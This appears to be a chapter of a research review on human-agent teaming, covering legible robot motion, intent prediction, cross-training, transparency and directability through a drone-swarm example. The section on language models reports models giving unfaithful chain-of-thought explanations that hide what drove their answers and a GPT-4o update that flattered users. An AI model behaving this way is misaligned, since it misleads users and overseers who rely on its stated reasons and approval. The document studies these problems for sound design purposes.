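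A longer account by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describes a test with 432 people recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and scored more points for an early correct answer.

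The legible movements scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Participants also rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale of how well the movements matched their expectations. Both effects were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation.

HERB's legible movement matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one, contrary to the theory. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A single cost function therefore can't capture what everyone expects from an unfamiliar machine.

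In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, exaggerating the dot's departure from the expected path made its goal clearer up to a point, after which more exaggeration didn't help. The researchers then showed 90 people the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how unpredictable a legible movement may become.

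These participants only watched, but Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested the two kinds of motion in a physical task that people did with a robot. The results suggested that both could improve performance and make the work more fluent, and that people felt more trust or comfort. Other researchers have applied the method to small drones. When two farms lie in nearly the same direction from the base, a drone could veer slightly outward early to show the commander which one it will inspect.

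### How an agent predicts people

An agent can use the same calculation to infer a person's goal, which engineers call intent recognition. Suppose a technician starts to reach towards a wrench and a screwdriver lying side by side, and the movement has a likelihood of 0.6 if she wants the wrench and 0.4 if she wants the screwdriver. With equal priors, the robot would put the probability that she wants the wrench at 60%.

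A user model, which is a stored description of a particular person's habits, knowledge or current state, can supply a better prior. If the technician has picked the wrench 80% of the time at this step, the probability that she will pick it now rises to about 86%. But the better an agent knows someone's habits, the more evidence it needs before it predicts an exception, so it can miss a change of plan. If she now reaches slightly more towards the screwdriver, so that the likelihoods are 0.4 for the wrench and 0.6 for the screwdriver, the robot still puts the probability of the wrench at 73%.

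An agent may need to interpret more than its partner's movements. According to *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, an agent in fighter aviation needs usable models of the pilot's intent, attention, workload and capacity. Researchers have tried to infer some of these from physiological measurements. Klein and colleagues report that Woods and the aviation researcher Charles Billings were sceptical of machines that change their behaviour based on such estimates. A pause may mean that the pilot is confused, thinking or listening to the radio, and a machine that guesses wrong may offer help at the wrong time.

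Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that an agent in a team assembled for one occasion may have little or no time to develop a user model, so it has to rely on quickly identifying each person's role, capabilities and responsibilities. It might predict that the base commander will want to know about a threat, because any commander would, but not know that this one prefers pictures to text.

The most useful prediction may be about what a partner will fail to foresee. Klein and colleagues describe flight management systems in which a pilot makes a choice without realising that it will have consequences later in the flight. An ideal partner would spot the consequences the pilot was likely to miss and mention them. To do this, an agent needs to predict the course of the flight and estimate what the pilot expects to happen.

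### Learning by swapping roles

Human teams use cross-training to learn to predict each other. Each member practises the others' jobs to learn what they involve and when a colleague is likely to need something. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah of MIT adapted the method to a person and a robot. Their 2013 paper, *Human-robot cross-training*, compared it in experiments with 36 people to standard reinforcement learning, in which the person trains the robot by rewarding or penalising its actions.

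In the experiment, one partner placed screws and the other drilled them in. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling, while others want the robot to drill each one as soon as it is in place. During cross-training, the person first placed the screws while the robot drilled, which let the robot learn that person's order of work. They then swapped roles so the person could show how they wanted the drilling done.

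People and robots worked together better after cross-training than after training with rewards. Assembly's *New Technology Lets People, Robots Work Together* reports that cross-trained teams spent 71% more time with both partners moving at the same time, and that the people in them spent 41% less time idle. These participants were also more likely to say that the robot had worked as they preferred, and they trusted it more.

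MIT News reports that after cross-training, the robot's learning algorithm was also much less uncertain about what the person would do next. The researchers measured this uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next action. If a robot considers three actions equally likely, the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If it gives one action a 90% probability and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.57 bits. Low entropy means only that the robot is confident, so a test of its predictions also has to measure how often they are right.

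The evidence that people became better at predicting the robot is less direct. They waited less and spent more time working while the robot worked, as one would expect if they knew what it was going to do. But cross-training differed from reward training both in having the partners swap roles and in giving the robot demonstrations, which carry much more information than rewards. Comparing cross-training with demonstrations given without a role swap would show how much the swap itself contributed.

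Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015), in *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, again found significant gains in performance and trust. They also discuss using the robot's model of its partner to detect human errors. If someone who drills after every screw leaves one undrilled, the robot could ask about it. As with the wrench, it would first have to consider whether the person changed the plan on purpose.

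### When adaptation makes an agent harder to predict

In cross-training, the robot adapts to its partner before the job begins. If an agent keeps adapting during the job, its partner has to predict behavior that keeps changing. Klein and colleagues state that making an agent more adaptable also makes it less predictable.

Suppose the drones' software detects that the commander never opens reports about herders, so it stops sending them. She has learned that the software reports everyone near the base, so when no report arrives, she assumes nobody is there. The software has adapted correctly to her habit, but the change has made her understanding of the software wrong.

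Coordination can be worse when both partners adapt than when only one does. Suppose a nurse and a delivery robot meet in a hospital corridor every morning. They pass smoothly if both keep right or both keep left, but today one kept right and the other left, so they blocked each other. If both switch tomorrow, they will block each other again, and this will continue for as long as both respond to each failure by switching. If only one switches, they will pass smoothly. When each switches independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one does is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If one partner always keeps to the same side, the other can learn which side that is and adapt to it.

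Klein and colleagues raise the possibility that operators may adapt less themselves when a system takes the initiative in adjusting to their style, because each adjustment may confuse them. They also note that a component that decides when to adjust has limited competence. An agent that loosens its reporting rules when the commander seems busy may misjudge whether she is, and she then has to predict the agent's estimate of her workload as well as how it will fly.

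But refusing to adapt also causes problems. The self-play cooks described earlier didn't adjust to their partners, so people had to work around them, while Zhang and colleagues' participants found the most adaptable agent less frustrating than the others. In a simple kitchen, though, an agent's adjustments are easy to see, and someone who watches a cook step aside or pick up an onion can respond within seconds. The herder example is more dangerous because the commander can't see that a rule has changed and may act on the old one for weeks.

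Designers therefore have good reason to treat visible and hidden adjustments differently. A drone might be free to change its route to stay out of a helicopter's way, but need approval before changing what it reports. Engineers can also set fixed limits on how the agent adapts, so that the commander can at least predict what it will never do.

### Updates that break expectations

Software can also change overnight when its developers improve it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues examined systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. With experience, users learn which cases the system handles well and which they should check. An update can make the system more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where users have learned to accept its advice.

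Bansal and colleagues measured this by compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

In an invented set of 100 cases, the old version is right on 80, and its user has learned exactly which ones. She accepts its advice on those 80 and decides the other 20 correctly herself, so the team gets all 100 right. The new version is right on 85 cases, but these include only 70 of the original 80, which gives a compatibility of 70/80, or 87.5%. If she relies on the new version for the same 80 cases and still decides the other 20 herself, she accepts ten wrong answers, and the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90% even though the machine's has risen from 80% to 85%.

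In experiments, people who had learned when to rely on a simulated adviser did worse after an incompatible update, even though the adviser had become more accurate. The researchers proposed training new versions with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make. This usually reduces accuracy, so a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for predictability. That depends partly on how long users will take to learn the new version's weaknesses and how serious their mistakes will be in the meantime.

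An update to a language model can change far more than which answers are right. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A user who had learned to treat the model's approval of a plan as a sign that the plan was sound would have had no warning that this sign had become less reliable.

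In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which did better on many tests. Many users objected to losing GPT-4o, and the company soon made it available again to paying customers. Some users missed its tone and others had built their ways of working on it, so we can't tell from the protest how much of the trouble came from users failing to predict what the new model would do. Neither episode provides a before-and-after measure of how well people worked with the model, as Bansal and colleagues' study of a simulated adviser did.

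Organisations that build on language models can often keep using a fixed version for a time and test its successor on their own work before they switch. Human-agent teams should include their human members in that test. If the drones' software receives a new model overnight, a commander who has spent a month learning what the old one reports needs a chance to learn what has changed before she again relies on the absence of a report.

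## Observability: what an agent shows of its state and plans

A commander who no longer knows what a missing report means needs to see more of what the drones are doing. Observability is the visibility of an agent's state, knowledge and intentions. Johnson and colleagues treat it as mutual, so the drones should also be able to notice and interpret the commander's signals.

In a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, scientists directed a robot in a distant desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context they needed to sort out problems.

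Many researchers now use the word transparency, and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* lists observability as one of its older names. Transparency has two nearly opposite meanings, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Someone operating a robot arm remotely may want seeing-through, a connection so quick and natural that the machine seems to disappear. Seeing-into makes the machine's own workings visible, and only this meaning matches observability.

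Observability helps with all three of Klein and colleagues' requirements. If the map shows that drone 3 is on the ground, the commander and the software can both refer to its current state, which supports common ground. If the map also shows each drone's planned route, she can predict where it will be in ten minutes. She can stop an unnecessary search in good time only if she knows it is about to start.

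Observability differs from common ground, interpredictability and directability. If a drone's operator misreads her map display or never looks at it, the display adds nothing to their common ground. A drone that flies a fixed timetable is predictable even when it is out of radio contact. A recall button lets the operator direct a drone whose position and plans she doesn't know.

### State, intention and explanation

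A drone displays its state when its position and battery level appear on the map. It states an intention when it reports that it will search the north farm next. It explains that decision when it adds that a van turned off towards the farm. A robot can also convey an intention without words, as with the legible reaching movements described earlier.

The commander can compare the drone's displayed position with what a sentry sees, and she can check the intention by waiting a few minutes to see what the drone does. The explanation is much harder to check because the drone would fly to the farm in the same way whatever its reason was.

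An explanation can nevertheless be the most useful of the three. Suppose the commander knows that the van belongs to the farmer. If she hears only that the drone is going to the farm, she has no reason to think this matters. Once she hears why it is going there, she can cancel the search. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) makes the same point about planning software. Its users may realize that a plan is poor only when they learn that it was made to satisfy a constraint that no longer matters.

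Explanations can also be local, about a single decision, or global, about how the system works in general. The pilots who lost their altitude limits when they changed runways needed a global explanation that entering a new runway deletes the limits. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest testing explanations by asking people to predict what the system will decide, which is a stricter test than asking whether they found the explanation clear.

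### Blocks World for Teams

Johnson's group had argued that giving a machine more autonomy can make it harder to work with, unless its designers also support the links between the partners. *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes two experiments on this with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. Players search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set colour order. They can't see each other, and can see only the blocks in their current room.

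In the main experiment, 24 students at Delft University of Technology each played with a software agent. They played once at each of four levels of autonomy, which differed in what the agent did for itself:

| Level | Moving and handling blocks | Choosing a room to search | Choosing whether to search or deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Mostly agent | Person | Person |
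| 3 | Mostly agent | Agent | Person |
| 4 | Agent | Agent | Agent |

At level 1 the participant was in effect steering two robots, while at level 4 the agent worked entirely by itself. The researchers designed the agent never to make mistakes and to remember everything it had seen, so that nobody could lose time by trusting a faulty agent. It reported when it had finished an assigned task but gave no other information.

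As the agent's autonomy increased, participants found it less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands. They also became less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next, which the researchers call opacity.

Johnson and colleagues had expected that, as autonomy increased, the agent's opacity would at some point outweigh the effort it saved. Average completion times improved at first and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20), which they attribute to large variations between rounds.

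They also point out that full autonomy was not the fastest condition for 83% of participants (20 of 24). This is only slightly more than the 75% (18 of 24) expected by chance with four conditions.

At level 4, the participant and the agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, although the team needed only one of each. This hardly ever happened at the other levels. The agent also blocked the participant's way into a room much more often at level 4. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five at level 4 and three at level 1, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

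The agent spent far less time idle at the higher levels, but the teams didn't finish significantly faster, so level 4 would have looked like a success if only the agent's activity had been measured.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose level 3 and 17% chose level 4. They also preferred to play with the level 3 agent again, and this difference was significant. Their reasons included that they could anticipate the agent and that it was "automatic, but still have control". Some called the level 3 agent the cleverest, although the level 4 agent could do more by itself.

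The experiment is good evidence that an agent can become easier to manage and harder to follow at the same time, even if it never makes a mistake. It doesn't establish that full autonomy slowed the teams down. It also doesn't isolate the effect of observability, because moving from level 3 to level 4 took away a decision as well as information. Some participants may have enjoyed making the plan, and the researchers suspect that this mattered. A fifth condition, with a fully autonomous agent that displayed which block it was going to fetch, could have separated the effects of losing the decision and losing the information.

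The other experiment examined what people tell each other in this game when they can talk freely. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight. About 60% of their communication consisted of progress updates, such as saying that someone had just picked up a block, and information about where the colours were. They could have finished the task without any of this, so it is an example of soft interdependence.

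When the order of colours was simple, the players mostly talked about where blocks were and who should do what. As the order became more complex, they tried to coordinate more often and talked mainly about their progress. The level 4 agent had provided almost none of this information. Every team was free to talk, so the experiment measured how often people share such information, not how much it improves their results.

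### The US Army's transparency model

Designers also need a way to decide what an agent should show. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model for this purpose. It has three levels of information, modelled on perception, understanding and projection, the three parts of situation awareness. For a drone on its way to the north farm, they might contain the following:

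- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Drone 2 is over the well and will fly to the farm.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it has considered. A van turned off towards the farm, and drone 2 is the nearest one with enough charge.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. Drone 2 will arrive in four minutes, but dust may prevent it from getting a clear picture.

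Level 1 combines state and intention, level 2 is an explanation, and level 3 adds a forecast that the commander can later compare with what happens.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the model in a simulated control room. Participants sent uncrewed vehicles on missions to defend a base. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the alternative was better because the agent hadn't taken something into account, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

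Operators misuse such an agent when they accept its wrong advice, and disuse it when they reject its correct advice. A display that merely made people trust the agent more would reduce disuse but increase misuse. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that both were lower when participants saw the agent's reasoning, with or without its projections. Participants made the best decisions when they saw all three levels, without taking longer or reporting a greater workload.

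Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and separated uncertainty from the other projections. Performance was again best when the agent showed everything, including its uncertainty, and workload again stayed the same, but this time participants took longer to decide when they had more to read. The improvement in accuracy therefore seems more dependable than the earlier finding that the added information doesn't slow decisions.

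The benefit of showing uncertainty also depended on the task. In another experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Seeing the robot's projections helped them understand its reasoning and predict its future state, but also seeing its uncertainty made no further difference.

In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. Eight used the SAT model. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, at least when people were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

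Each trial in the laboratory's tests was a "frozen slice of time" that didn't depend on the trials before it, an important limitation that its own researchers point out in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019). A base commander's earlier decisions affect her later ones. If she sends drone 2 to the farm, it won't be available when something happens at the gate, and she may still be reading about the farm at that point.

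They also want transparency to work in both directions. The squad robot's display took a small step towards this by showing the robot's estimate of what its human teammates were doing. If it showed the squad as resting when they had taken cover, a soldier could notice the mistake before the robot acted on it.

### When more information doesn't help

In one of the Army's own experiments, an agent's explanation lost its benefit when it included one more detail, the age of the information behind it. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had participants supervise a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestions. Another also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third saw the reason and the age of the information, for example one hour.

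Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer bad suggestions and chose better routes than those who saw only the suggestions. But when the agent also showed the age of the information, performance fell to about the level seen with no reason, while participants reported more trust in the agent. The age was accurate but hard to use, because fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened.

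In a follow-up experiment, participants could also see what was happening on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons had little effect on how readily they accepted its suggestions. This makes sense if people need an explanation mainly when they can't judge a suggestion for themselves. The age of the information again seemed to do harm.

The amount of information matters less than how easily people can use it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Some saw no additional information, some saw bar charts of the system's scores for each vehicle, and others saw the same charts with symbols showing how the system had calculated the scores. In half of the missions the system also recommended a vehicle, and its recommendations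 were right 82.5% of the time.

Participants took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision without the charts, 19.9 seconds with the simpler charts and 15.7 seconds with the more detailed ones. With the detailed charts, people didn't have to work out where the scores came from. Their workload was also lower than with the simpler charts.

Gegoff and colleagues had also suspected that people would use the information better if they had no recommendation to rely on. Participants were slightly better at detecting errors in the charts without one (94% against 93%). But the charts improved their choices of vehicle only when the system also made a recommendation. This result is tentative, because the test of whether the charts' effect depended on the recommendation was not significant.

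More seriously, explanations can make people agree with a machine whether or not it is right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes transparency as usually helpful, but mentions studies that found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, simple confidence scores did not help participants use the advice more accurately.

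Language models can write a persuasive explanation for almost any recommendation, which makes this bias more important. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. But their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on correct ones, and their decisions were no more accurate on average. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which could be a serious drawback for someone defending a base.

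*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped people considerably on a different kind of task, answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right 60% of the time. Participants scored 48.5% when they saw only its answers, worse than if they had accepted every one, and 72.5% when they also saw its explanations.

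They agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers when they had its explanations. From the other figures, we can estimate the share r of its wrong answers that they corrected:

0.60 × 89.2% + 0.40 × r = 72.5%, so r ≈ 47%.

Even in this favourable case, they failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

The result may have been better because an LSAT question contains everything needed to judge an answer, so a reader can check the explanation against the text and find the flaw. A commander who reads that a van is behaving suspiciously can't check the claim without the video. Drones could therefore show her the evidence along with their conclusion, as van Diggelen and colleagues' proactive communication function does when it opens the camera pictures for a suspicious contact.

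People can also read too much into being given an explanation. Mueller and colleagues point out that speakers normally leave out what the listener already understands. If the drones explain every routine turn, the commander may wonder what she has missed.

### Reasons from language models

A conventional planning program can often explain a decision by printing the rule or calculation it used. A language model generates its explanation as text, in much the same way as it generates its answer, and the explanation may not match what determined the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the result.

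Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

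Other tests alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a serious mistake into a step of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

Researchers can also examine the computation inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts how Anthropic traced the internal workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases, undetectable from the text alone, in which the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

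*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. On other questions, a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that answers depend more on the written steps when the problem requires more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically for reasoning. Much of the evidence from hints comes from multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without writing out the steps, so the low percentages may not apply to a long and complicated plan.

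The reason an agent gives the base commander may be least reliable when the decision is simple. Suppose a language model controls the swarm and picks drone 2 over one other drone. Its stated reason is that drone 2 has more charge, but it may have picked drone 2 because that drone came first in its list. If so, and the commander orders it to give less weight to battery level, she will be correcting something that played no part in the choice.

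A chain of thought can be accurate in what it states and still omit something important. *Lie to Me* therefore distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to oversee a model. It reports that monitorability differs sharply between model families, so a commander can't assume what she has learned about one model's explanations will hold for its replacement.

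Designers can avoid the problem for states and intentions by taking information directly from the system instead of from the model's description. They can read a drone's position and battery level from its instruments. They can also display the plan that the flight software is about to carry out, so that the route shown matches the one the drone will fly.

Engineers can't directly measure the reason for a choice, but they can test a stated reason in simulation. In the example, they could give drone 2 less charge than the other drone and run the decision again. If the model still picks drone 2, battery level didn't decide the choice. They could then swap the order of the drones in the list, but only if they think to check whether order matters.

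## Directability: outside control that leaves an agent its autonomy

If the commander sees on her map that drone 2 is about to search the wrong farm, she needs directability, a way to deliberately change what her partner is doing.

Klein and colleagues distinguish directing a partner from adapting to one without instruction. If drone 3 detects that drone 2 is low on charge and covers part of drone 2's sector, it has adapted to its partner. If drone 2 asks for this help, or the commander orders it, one partner has directed another. An agent can also direct a person, as when a drone asks the commander to look at a picture it can't classify.

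More direction doesn't always improve coordination. Klein and colleagues think a relay coach who tried to tell the runners exactly when to pass the baton would only add confusion, because the runners have to signal the moment to each other. Direction can also come at a bad time. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which interruptions played a part. For example, air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist, and the pilots then missed critical steps. The commander should therefore leave split-second manoeuvres to the drones, and a drone shouldn't ask her about a blurred picture while she is organising an evacuation.

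### What an agent can do and what it may decide

Directability limits only one part of an agent's autonomy, its self-direction (what it may decide without permission). The agent keeps its self-sufficiency (what it can do without help).

If the commander forbids drone 3 from flying over the village, the drone loses some self-direction, but it can still navigate, avoid obstacles and find its way home without help. Another drone might be free to choose any route but keep getting lost. Better navigation software would make that drone more self-sufficient without giving it new permissions.

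Self-sufficiency can make an agent easier to direct. If a drone can plan a search, the commander can tell it to search the farm instead of working out the route herself and giving it coordinates. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar trend in robotics, where direction is moving from individual tasks towards shared initiative and standing agreements as machines get better at planning their own work.

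### Forms of direction

People can direct agents through single orders, standing rules or something in between. The table gives an invented example of each main form.

| Form | What the person settles | What the agent still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tasking | The next task, perhaps with a route | How to carry it out | Drone 2 is to photograph the well |
| Delegation by named plays | Which prepared plan to use, and any changes to it | The details of the plan | Two drones are to run "farm search" from the north |
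| Management by exception | Whether to step in | Everything until a problem arises | The swarm patrols alone and calls her about a suspicious van |
| Work agreement | A duty or prohibition that the agent accepts | Everything the agreement leaves open | Drone 3 will report any vehicle that stops at the gate |
| Policy | A rule for a whole group, enforced from outside | Everything the rule leaves open | No drone may fly over the village |

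A team can use several of these methods at once, and van Diggelen and colleagues want it to be able to switch between them. Direct tasking suits an agent that can do a job but doesn't know enough about the team's goal to choose the next one. An agent still in training needs constant feedback. A drone that patrols well by itself in clear weather may need individual tasks in a dust storm.

The best form can also differ between parts of the same decision. *Designing by Degree* compares three designs for delegating work to an uncrewed naval vessel. Throughout a decision, one delegated tasks and another delegated goals. The third, a mixed design, gave the machine different amounts of authority at different stages. The experts who evaluated them thought the mixed design best reflected operational, regulatory and technical realities.

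### Delegation by named plays

A sports coach can call a play by name because the players have already learned it. The players still decide how to respond to what happens on the field. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) applies this idea to machines and describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed aircraft.

They argue that delegation requires the supervisor and the subordinates to share a hierarchical model of the task. For a farm search, the top level might be the whole search. The next level might consist of flying there, circling the buildings and photographing vehicles, and the lowest level might consist of individual turns. The commander could delegate the whole search, or specify that the drones must circle at a certain height and leave the rest to them. This works only if she and the software divide the task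 in the same way. If the software's version of "farm search" leaves out the barns, she may think the drones have searched them when they haven't.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple delegation interface in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against a team of the same size. Depending on the interface, they could call automated plays, steer the robots by setting points for them to pass through, or do both.

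In the first experiment, the delegation interface led to more successful missions and shorter completion times when the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a participant could assign a play to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces produced better performance with four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight. This may be because choosing how to control each robot takes time, and a person with eight robots has less time for each. The commander may therefore benefit from detailed control over a few drones but need simpler commands for a large swarm.

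### Management by exception

Under management by exception, the commander can overrule the drones at any time, but she will do so only if she notices that something is wrong. Problems are harder to notice when the drones are usually right.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues on this problem. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with information such as distances and left the judgement to the participants. The other versions recommended pairings by ranking all the options, showing the top three or naming the best one. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

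Correct recommendations made participants faster and more accurate, and accuracy improved most when the software named a single best option. Wrong recommendations of all three kinds sharply reduced accuracy, but there was no such drop when the software provided only information. The harm from wrong recommendations was greater with the software that was right 80% of the time, probably because participants had less reason to expect an error.

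Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend extensive automation for collecting and analysing information, but only moderate automation for high-risk decisions unless the machine is perfectly reliable. If a commander's drones label a van as hostile and their labels are nearly always right, an override button won't help her much when they are wrong. She also needs a reason to doubt the label, such as a view of the van before she sees how the drones have labelled it.

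### Orders that an agent can answer

A drone may also have information that should make the commander reconsider an order. Van Diggelen and colleagues call an order that leaves room for this a soft directive. Their example is a drone that receives an order to fly back to the command post and has one of three reasons to answer instead of simply obeying:

- Incapability. The battery may be too low for the flight. The drone should report this instead of trying and failing.
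- Conflict with the team's goal. The drone may know that the return flight would expose it to enemy fire, although the team wants to keep it safe. If it can find a better alternative, it should propose it.
- Competing orders. The drone may still be on its way to photograph another area. Whether it should finish that job first probably depends on how long it would take, and if this is unclear, the drone should discuss it with the commander.

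Van Diggelen and colleagues quote a well-known remark by Nicholas Jennings and colleagues: "Objects do it for free, agents do it for money". In an object-oriented program, an object runs a function whenever another part of the program calls it. An agent first compares the request with its other goals and commitments.

The TNO group developed the Human-Agent Team Communication Language (HATCL) for such exchanges. It is based on FIPA-ACL, an earlier language for communication between software agents. Every message has a *performative*, a label for what the sender is trying to do. The ten performatives are inform, query, subscribe, request, propose, accept, reject, cancel, understood and not understood. Other fields identify the sender, the receiver, the content and any earlier message being answered. Each message also specifies an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines terms such as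 "vehicle" or "plan".

Suppose the commander asks drone 2 to return to the post, five kilometres away, but the drone has only enough charge to fly three. It can reject the request, tell her about its battery and propose landing at a nearby farm instead. If she accepts, both have a record of the new plan. HATCL specifies the information and its purpose but not its form, so she could hear the proposal or read it on a screen.

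The drone's objection may also be mistaken. The drone might mistake gunfire from the unit's own troops along the route for an attack, or the commander might need it so urgently that she accepts the risk. The reply gives her a chance to supply the information the drone lacks, but it also takes time. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that a soft directive is still difficult to define exactly. A usable definition would have to specify what the drone does if the commander repeats the order.

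### Work agreements

The commander and the drones can avoid many of these discussions by settling the matter in advance. A work agreement is an explicit obligation or prohibition that one partner proposes and another accepts, and that binds when a stated condition holds. The debtor is the party that owes the behaviour, and the creditor is the party to whom it is owed. Van Diggelen and colleagues write an obligation in roughly this form:

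⟨creditor, debtor, condition, O(action)⟩

For example, drone 3 might owe the commander a report whenever a vehicle stops at the gate:

⟨commander, drone 3, a vehicle stops at the gate, O(report it within 30 seconds)⟩

The symbol O comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In standard deontic logic, forbidding an action is the same as requiring its omission, so F(a) = O(¬a), and an action is permitted if there is no obligation to omit it, so P(a) = ¬O(¬a). These definitions let software detect some conflicts before launch. If one agreement requires drone 3 to fly over the village at noon and another forbids it, the software finds both O(a) and O(¬a) for the same time.

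The agreement about the gate would go through these stages:

1. Proposal. The commander proposes it to drone 3. At this point the drone owes her nothing.
2. Acceptance or rejection. The drone can reject the agreement, for instance because it will be too far from the gate to see it. If it accepts, it becomes the debtor.
3. Activation. The agreement has no effect on the drone's behaviour until the condition holds. If no vehicle stops at the gate all day, it is never activated.
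4. Satisfaction or violation. A van stops at 10.15. If the drone reports it within 30 seconds, it satisfies the agreement, and otherwise it violates it.

The parties can generally also cancel an agreement, although higher rules may prevent this. If drone 3 could withdraw without telling the commander, she would keep relying on a report that it no longer owed her. A duty to inform, like the one in Levesque and colleagues' definition of joint commitment, would avoid this problem.

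The agreement also needs an end, or the drone might still be reporting every delivery van a month later. The formal model in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* (Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx, 2018) includes a lifespan, along with the creditor, debtor, condition, required behaviour and acceptance.

Work agreements can cover different periods. A single request in HATCL acts as an agreement for one purpose. Other agreements might describe the current plan, the rules of engagement for a mission or the doctrine that applies as long as the machine is in service. They can also set rules for teamwork itself, such as when a drone must ask a person to decide.

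Agreements are especially useful when the partners won't be able to communicate later. TNO's minehunter crew could agree with an underwater vehicle that it will surface if it finds an object it can't identify and has had no contact for an hour. Soldiers who search several houses with the same robot can revise their agreement with it after each house.

### Semantic anchors

A drone can accept an agreement in HATCL and still fail to follow it if nothing connects the agreement to the drone's flight software. Van Diggelen and colleagues call such a connection a semantic anchor, which relates a term in the team's language to something inside the autonomous system.

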